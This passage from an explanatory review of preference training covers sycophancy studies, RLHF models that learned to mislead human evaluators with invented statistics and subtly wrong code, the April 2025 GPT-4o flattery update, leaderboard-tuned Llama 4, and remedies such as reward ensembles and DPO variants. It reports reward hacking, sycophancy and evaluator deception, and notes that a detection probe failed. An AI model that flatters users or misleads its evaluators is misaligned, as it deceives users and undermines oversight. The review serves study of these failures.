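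$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly labellers favour the feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is a sum of feature weights. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from training, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

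Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features of labellers' choices, though not always the top one. Labellers also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, but strong optimisation can amplify a bias of that size. If labellers preferred each agreeing answer over each non-agreeing one 56% of the time, the optimum at 1/β = 10 would raise a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 74%.

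The regression can't show that labellers preferred falsehoods, because users are often right, and an answer that matches their beliefs is then correct. GPT-4 also supplied the features, so any errors it made in identifying truth or agreement would affect the weights.

### A correction against a persuasive falsehood

Sharma and colleagues directly tested the choice between truth and agreement. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from TruthfulQA and a podcast on health fads, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 model assigned to each being true.

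Researchers prepared three responses to each misconception: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

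Five crowd-workers without internet access also compared each agreeing answer with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These results show what can happen under difficult conditions and do not estimate how often ordinary labellers reward falsehoods. The researchers instructed a model to write the answers that agreed with the misconception and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 drafts, but they did not select the corrections this way. The crowd-workers also judged answers to a stranger's misconception, and people who held it themselves might have chosen the agreeing answer more often.

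*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it. The crowd-workers' choices only partly answer this objection, because they show which answer people preferred but not whether anyone found the agreeing answer flattering or insincere.

### Why a better fit does not help

Gao and colleagues took their labels from a gold model, so a proxy that matched its scores perfectly would have had no errors to exploit. When people supply the labels, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly reproduces every mistake they make consistently.

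Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of a reward model for summaries by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Accuracy here means agreement with the labellers, so if labellers prefer a persuasive falsehood, a more accurate reward model will predict that preference better.

Asking more people about each pair helps only if most of them are right. Suppose each labeller independently has a 40% chance of picking the falsehood. A majority of five then picks it 32% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority picks it 68% of the time, so voting makes a wrong label more likely. Voting helps least on difficult questions, where labellers are most likely to share a mistake.

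### How optimisation changed sycophancy

A bias in the reward need not make a model more sycophantic in every way, because the reward also favours truthfulness and other qualities. Sharma and colleagues tracked three kinds of sycophancy:

- *Feedback sycophancy* is praising a text more when the user claims to like it.
- *Answer sycophancy* is changing an answer to fit the user's tentative suggestion.
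- *Mimicry sycophancy* is repeating a user's mistake, in this case naming the wrong poet for a famous poem.

The researchers first used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-n sampling, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. The two methods used different starting models and prompts, and the effect of a reward depends on which of a model's possible answers score highly.

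The reward model may still be biased even if sycophancy decreases. The researchers also ran best-of-n with the same reward model after adding an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. The selected answers were consistently less sycophantic than without it.

In a harder test, the researchers told a model to agree with the misconceptions and sampled 4,096 answers to each. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that Claude 2's reward model selected was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always prefers the truth would have selected a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time, when none of the sampled answers was truthful. For about half of these misconceptions, the reward model therefore selected a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

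Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining and SFT contribute too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 open checkpoints from five model lineages. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every checkpoint after further training. The stages studied include SFT, so imitation alone may be enough to produce this behaviour. When the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

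### Convincing people of wrong answers

Sycophantic answers appeal to people who already hold a belief. A model might also learn to convince people who have no view on the question and are trying to find the right answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using 150 hours of human evaluation on two tasks whose answers they could check independently.

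The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Several people without a time limit had established which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote programs for problems from APPS, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test, 34 on average. The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained with SFT and then PPO.

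For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of task and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, while true correctness correlated with them at 0.49 and two people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

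Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after PPO.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
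|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positives, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, calculated only on problems that both models got wrong, so a difference in correctness cannot explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

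Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the PPO model's outputs, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weaker for programs (p = 0.049) than for questions (p = 0.003 with either reward model). Evaluators did not try less hard when judging the PPO model's outputs, and they spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before PPO training).

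Evaluators' explanations suggest how the wrong outputs convinced them. The SFT model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one began by defending answer A but ended by defending B. The PPO model's arguments were more consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the SFT model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

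Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness improved, and false positives increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than PPO itself.

### Intended and unintended misleading

Wen and colleagues distinguish *intended* misleading, which researchers induce through an unusual reward, training data or prompt, from *unintended* misleading, which arises from ordinary training. They classify the human study by Sharma and colleagues as intended, because its prompts told the model to deceive people, and the long answers reported by Singhal and colleagues as unintended but not misleading. Wen and colleagues present their own experiment as the first systematic study of unintended misleading.

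Methods that detect models deliberately trained to mislead may fail on models that became misleading through ordinary training. Earlier researchers trained a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. A *probe*, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, detected the flawed programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their PPO model's programs, it did little better than chance.

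### An attempt to replicate the experiment

Researchers disagree about whether the experiment represents ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that it cut the QuALITY passages to about 480 tokens before giving them to the language model during training. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. Neither reward model received any of the passage during PPO, so their scores could depend on how an argument sounded but not on whether the passage supported it.

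With so little information, the language model could rarely do better than guess. In the replication, PPO produced models that chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can process longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but withheld the passage again, accuracy remained close to chance. The missing passage therefore explains much of the original failure to improve.

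They conclude that the experiment provides little evidence about standard RLHF. Wen and colleagues reply that the restrictions were realistic, because training programs often shorten long inputs and people with limited time cannot check a long text. In a response published with the critique, they also describe intention as a spectrum and stand by their claim that the misleading was unintended. But a labeller who can skim a passage still has more information than a reward model that never receives it. The question-answering results are better evidence of what happens when a reward cannot detect errors than of how often this occurs in practice.

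Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so their replication does not show whether people would still be misled. They define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, and by that definition it disappeared with the new model even when the text was missing. But a model could still become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model.

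The programming result is less vulnerable to the critique because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward did measure part of what makes a program correct. However, about a third of the descriptions were too long and had their endings cut off, and the 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code. The main reservation is that researchers designed this reward to imitate human checking rather than learning it from human choices.

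Other objections concern the evaluators. Three minutes was enough to search a 5,000-token passage for evidence but not to read it all, which takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. Wen and colleagues took the time limits from earlier studies. They acknowledge that they did not test people with different levels of skill, or feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong. They also warn that much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous, untrained people who may spend only a minute on a judgement. Evaluators with more time or expertise might have avoided many of the errors, but they would have been less like the people whose choices often train models.

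Both models were also small by current standards. A stronger model might answer more questions correctly and so gain less approval from persuasion, or it might write errors that are harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in released systems trained on user feedback, as with a 2025 update to GPT-4o. They add that feedback from paid labellers differs in important ways from user feedback, and that the experiment provides little evidence about whether, or how strongly, labeller feedback makes models misleading.

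## Case reports from laboratories and released systems

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and changed one thing at a time. Case reports cover larger systems, including one with hundreds of millions of users, but they have no control because nobody retrains the released model without the suspected signal. Developers also usually choose what to disclose, and unnoticed faults go unreported, so we cannot tell from these cases how common such faults are. When a model exploits flaws in a programmed test or an automatic scorer, the problem is different because the signal does not represent anyone's preferences.

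### Summaries copied from the source

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) describes training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers picked the best of four summaries. OpenAI fitted a reward model to 60,000 of these choices, retraining it 19 times as the language model changed. It instructed labellers to mark down summaries containing information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying.

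The resulting model mostly copied whole sentences, though it learned to skip greetings and other preambles. A second model, given supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries before the reinforcement learning, copied far less. Its paraphrases were often wrong, with errors such as swapped names, and labellers liked them less.

| | Reinforcement learning only | SFT first |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole, Reddit | 71% | 6% |
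| Sentences copied whole, news | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries out of 30, Reddit | 26 | 11 |
| Accurate summaries out of 30, news | 29 | 20 |
| Labellers' choice between the two, Reddit | 80% | 20% |
| Labellers' choice between the two, news | 74% | 26% |

Labellers preferred the copying model's summaries to those written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. They also preferred the output of a program that copied the first three sentences of the text, choosing it over the human summaries 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news. The program narrowly beat the trained model as well.

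The team considered two explanations for the copying. Training could have reinforced it for its accuracy alone, since copying is the easiest way to be accurate and the untrained model already did it occasionally. But that would not explain why labellers preferred copies to summaries written by people, and the team suspected that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary was copied because this is quick. Team members agreed with each other on the best of four Reddit summaries about 60% of the time, but with the labellers less than half the time.

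The researchers did not catch the problem during training because new labels fed into the reward model while the language model was still learning. By the time a quality check exposed a careless labeller, the reward model had often learned from some of that person's choices. The final evaluation could not reveal the mismatch either, because it used the same pool of labellers. The researchers found it by measuring how much the models copied and by checking summaries themselves. They planned to collect labels in batches in future to leave more time for quality control.

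The comparisons between models show directly that labellers rewarded copying, so the cause is better established here than in most cases. Their reasons are less certain, because the team did not repeat the experiment with labellers told to penalise copying.

### A reward with the wrong sign

The same project had a more dramatic failure on another task, in which the model continued an excerpt from a book in a positive and happy tone. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The combined effect was that training favoured the lowest-scoring text while still keeping the model close to natural language. The optimum for such an objective is

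$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out after the run had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt the assembly line.

The team found the bug that caused the failure. The reward model was not at fault, since it had correctly learned which text labellers disliked. The KL penalty kept the text fluent but did nothing to make its content acceptable.

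### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short account of the problem soon after the release and a longer one on 2 May.

OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Other studies have found that human choices also favour such answers.

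A small change in weights can have a large effect. Neither account gives the real weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. The flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall if the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, but 0.2 points ahead if it has 40%. With 1/β = 5, a model that initially flatters in 20% of its answers would flatter in 3% after training in the first case and about 40% in the second.

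Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. In the earlier experiments with simulated users, standard tests also often failed to detect harmful behaviour that a model had learned from thumbs-up ratings.

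By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish known limitations with each update.

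The rollback is good evidence that the update made the model more sycophantic, but it does not show which part of the update was responsible. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

The system prompt may also have contributed to the sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, which included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". He said the wording had changed after the rollback. OpenAI says its prompt change reduced much of the harm, but it could have done so whether the sycophancy came from the prompt or from training.

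OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but later reporting describes an internal warning. In November 2025, the *New York Times* published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, the team responsible for the model's tone had found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead because users in the A/B tests had come back more often. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the warning came outside the testing OpenAI described.

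*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) also suggests that the problem began before the April update. In March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in an extraordinary way. If those conversations were sycophantic, the April update cannot be the only cause of the problem.

The reporting suggests that user preferences may have influenced which version of the model was released as well as its training. Choosing between finished models is also a form of optimisation, even though it changes no weights.

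### Llama 4 on a voting site

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a site where people vote on anonymous answers. It ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

Testers noticed that the model performed differently on LMArena than elsewhere. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released model to its ranking. The released model ranked 32nd, whereas the experimental version had ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. When LMArena corrected for style, the experimental version dropped only to fifth place, so the features covered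 by the correction do not seem to explain most of its advantage. However, the difference in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality, because many models on the site had nearly equal scores.

LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The site also changed its policies. Meta replied that it had entered a chat-optimised version, one of many it was trying out. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". It is therefore fairly clear that Meta tuned the model to appeal to people, but the rankings do not show which training signal it used or whether the tuning made the model worse at anything.

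Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 anonymous models on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. The researchers argue that a company can test many variants privately and publish only the best, which amounts to best-of-n sampling with whole models instead of answers. They did not have the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure how much Meta gained.

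Picking the variant with the highest score selects partly for luck and partly for what voters actually prefer. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the limited number of votes adds random error of the same size. The highest-scoring variant will then be about 28 points above the average, and about 14 of those points will be luck. New votes after release will remove only those 14 points.

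The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. A 100-point lead on the site's scale means winning about 64% of votes. Arena, as the site is now called, objected that these figures depend on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues also entered two real variants of a Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Nine other models ranked between them, but the margins of error overlap.

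Arena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. The first claim is true if "better" means preferred by the site's voters, but a variant could win their votes with a style that makes the model less useful elsewhere. Willison criticised Arena's initial response for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner.

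In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the amount of SFT data fixed and increased the share that came from the site from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts with an automatic judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that a test with 500 prompts and no human votes does not represent its leaderboard. The experiment shows that training can improve results on one kind of evaluation more than on others, but not how much this affected the ranking of Llama 4 or any other released model.

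### Developers' own explanations since 2025

In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to improve style, personality and helpfulness, using other AI models to provide the rewards. The previous model had scored 0.07 on xAI's measure of sycophancy. Grok 4.1 scored 0.19 when it reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it did not, as Gizmodo reported from the company's documentation. The rate at which the model lied also rose, from 0.43 to 0.49 for the reasoning version, according to The Decoder, even though xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes training to make the model more honest. Rewards for a pleasing personality could have caused both increases, but a comparison of two releases cannot separate the effect of those rewards from the effects of other changes.

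In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" to a specific reward. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI discovered this while investigating complaints that the model was too familiar with users. It did not consider the habit alarming until it saw a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

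This time OpenAI found that 66.7% of goblin mentions were in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, though that setting accounted for only 2.5% of all answers. Nerdy answers averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as answers under other settings. The personality's prompt asked for playful language, which partly explained the difference. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher.

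The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. A habit learned in one setting can carry over to others because the network uses the same weights for all prompts. In the earlier experiment with simulated users, by contrast, the model learned to give harmful advice mostly to the users who rewarded it.

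OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, became SFT data for later training. It found many examples mentioning goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and others mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress those words.

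OpenAI has stronger evidence for the cause here than in the GPT-4o case, because it compared rewards for answers to the same task and tracked how the habit spread during training. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons or from a model following written criteria, so the case may not involve learned human preferences. It also reports no results from a model trained from the start without the reward and the contaminated data, so it is unclear whether removing them is enough to stop the habit.

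## Trials of remedies

Researchers can use a remedy to test an explanation. If overoptimisation comes from accidental errors in a single reward model, consulting several models should reduce it. If DPO makes chosen answers less likely by pushing too hard against rejected ones, a weaker push should keep the chosen answers probable. A successful remedy supports the explanation behind it, unless it works only by weakening the training overall. Filtering pairs by CHES score has already provided such support by stopping safety training from reducing refusals.

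### Several reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and most of the proxies had 44 million parameters. The researchers trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among labellers.

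They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to two invented answers, using 0.5 as the multiple in the third rule.

| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that one model overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer that all models rate alike | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

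Averaging still picks the first answer, because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. The two conservative rules pick the second.

With best-of-n, neither conservative rule led to overoptimisation, even at $n=12{,}500$, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

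PPO was harder to control. The conservative rules alone only reduced overoptimisation, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which lowered the gold reward considerably. The ensemble therefore preserved gold reward in a way that the penalty alone, which acts much like early stopping, could not.

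These results suggest that much of the overoptimisation in such experiments comes from errors that vary between training runs. Larger proxies and more data also helped, and the ensemble added to those gains.

### Errors that all the models share

Using more reward models helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of $k$ reward models have equal variance and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The standard deviation of their average error is then $\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/k}$ times that of a single model. Five models with independent errors would cut it by 55%. With a correlation of 0.65, five models would cut it by only 15%, and even an unlimited number would cut it by only 19%.

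Optimisation makes the remaining error worse by selecting answers with large errors. In a simulation with normally distributed errors, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compares the ensemble's largest average error among $K$ candidate answers with $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the average error. Enlarging the ensemble reduces $v$ only to the variance of the error that its members share, while a longer search keeps increasing $K$.

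Eisenstein and colleagues also studied ensembles in 2023 and concluded that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all members of an ensemble can have similar errors. Coste's five models learned from identical comparisons, so they would all have inherited any bias in the labels. The experiment did not expose this weakness because its labels came from the gold model, with at most random noise added. Human labellers share some preferences, such as a liking for answers that agree with them. Five models trained on their choices would probably all learn those preferences, in which case penalising disagreement between the models would have no effect.

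Disagreement between judges might still show where more training data would help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tested this by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO for three rounds. One copy was trained on the prompts where the judges disagreed most, and the other on the same number of random prompts. The first did better with all three random seeds, by 0.023 on average, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. The exact p-value was 0.25, the lowest a two-sided sign test can give with three seeds, so the trial was too small to settle the question.

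### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy for a bias that the labellers share. They require that training not make a model more likely than the reference model to endorse a user's false belief. Among the models that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum, and they prove that this model is unique. Developers can aim for it by subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user.

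For a single prompt, the penalty has to cancel the factor $m_1/m_0$, by which optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement, whenever that factor is above 1:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-A(x,y)\,\beta\,\max\{0,\;\log(m_1/m_0)\}$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects that belief. Every agreeing answer to the prompt loses the same amount, so the penalty does not change which of them the model prefers.

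In the example about muscle turning into fat, every agreeing answer scored 1 point above every correcting one, so the penalty is 1 point at any β, and agreement stays at 20%. In other cases, the penalty can depend on the strength of optimisation. In the constructed case where a few corrections score very highly, the penalty is 0.57 points at 1/β = 1 and zero at 1/β = 2, where optimisation already favours correction.

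The formula depends on detecting agreement reliably. Suppose a detector misses one in ten agreeing answers in the muscle example, so those answers keep their full reward. Agreement then rises from 20% to 29% at 1/β = 2, and to 80% at 1/β = 5. Strong optimisation moves the model towards the kinds of agreement the detector misses. The filter for harmful conversations had a similar effect in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment.

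Developers also need to know which beliefs are false, because $A$ only measures whether an answer endorses the user's position. A penalty applied to every prompt would also stop training from making the model agree more often with users who are right. The requirement only prevents an increase in $A$, so a model that was already sycophantic after SFT would remain so.

### Training on the chosen answers during DPO

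For DPO, the most direct remedy is to add a term to the loss that rewards the model for making the chosen answer likely. With the term averaged over tokens, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right]$$

One remedy adds an SFT loss on the chosen answers to the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the added term as an implicit safeguard against an adversarially chosen reward, so it is related to the conservative ensembles.

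In the earlier example with two weights, the gradients were $g_w=(1,0)$ for the chosen answer and $g_l=(2,1)$ for the rejected one, and both answers lost probability. Ignoring the division by length, the SFT term adds $\lambda g_w$ to the update. At the start of training, the chosen answer's log-probability then changes in proportion to $\lambda-\beta/2$, so it rises if λ is larger than β/2. DPO's part of the update shrinks as the gap between the answers grows, but the SFT term continues to push up the chosen answer's probability.

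*Smaug*, by Pal and colleagues, proposes DPO-Positive, which changes the DPO loss only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its reference value. It then reduces the margin inside σ in proportion to the fall in log-probability. In an earlier example with β = 0.1, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 4 and the rejected answer's by 16, which reduced the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.26. With an illustrative penalty of 5 times the fall, multiplied by β, the margin is −0.8 instead of 1.2 and the loss is 1.17 instead of 0.26, so making both answers less likely in this way no longer reduces the loss.

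Both methods protect only the answers in the dataset, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* shows how much can still go wrong outside it. Its author trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings with eight random seeds, using length-normalised DPO with an SFT term (β and λ were both 0.5). The chosen answers' implicit reward barely moved. At least 96% of the growth in the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers came from rejected answers becoming less likely.

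The author then tested three tasks with fixed output formats. The last column gives the average change in log-probability per token for the correct test answers.

| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details of a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a request to a software tool | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

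The model became worse at sorting queries into five categories, whichever seed was used. Halfway through training, almost 20% of its answers used invented category names. That share fell to about 11% by the end, but the model chose the wrong real category more often. The preference data had no examples of sorting, and most of the pairs favoured long analytical answers over short ones. The difference in style between those answers and the ones needed for sorting may explain the decline, although the data had no examples of the extraction task either, and performance on that task hardly got worse.

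A developer who watched only the chosen answers would have missed all this. The author did not try a run without the SFT term, so it is unknown whether the term limited the damage or added to it. The gap between chosen and rejected answers was about 7 when measured with the compressed weights used in training and about 3 with the original, uncompressed ones, which makes such gaps hard to compare between studies.

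### Pushing less against rejected answers

Another approach is to weaken the push that drives the fall. DPO-Shift, by Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $c$ below 1:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-c\,s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO-Shift paper proves that a small step of its method leaves the chosen answer's probability higher than a step of ordinary DPO does whenever the gradients of the two answers overlap. The drawback is usually a smaller gap between the answers. In the example with two weights, the changes are as follows, up to a common factor.

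| Factor $c$ | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

When the weight on the rejected answer is $c=0.25$, the chosen answer gains probability but the rejected one gains more, so the model learns the preference backwards. In experiments with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, smaller factors also made the chosen answers more probable, but the models ranked fewer pairs correctly. Raising the factor to 1.05 made Llama produce unreadable text. The results support overlapping gradients as a cause of the fall in the chosen answer's probability, because changing only the weight on the rejected answer changed that probability as predicted.

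A single factor also weakens the push against rejected answers that the model is still likely to give. *Gradient-Gated DPO*, by Mouiche and Bahi, weakens it only for those that have already become improbable. It multiplies the rejected answer's log ratio by a gate

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.1)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and below 0.01 when it is close to zero. A second version calculates $s$ from the answer's least likely tokens, since a few very improbable tokens can disappear in an average. Training treats the gate as a fixed number at each step, so the model cannot reduce its loss by manipulating it.

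The table compares the methods on Pythia-410M and HH-RLHF. Cal-DPO is a variant that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. The numbers are changes in log-probability.

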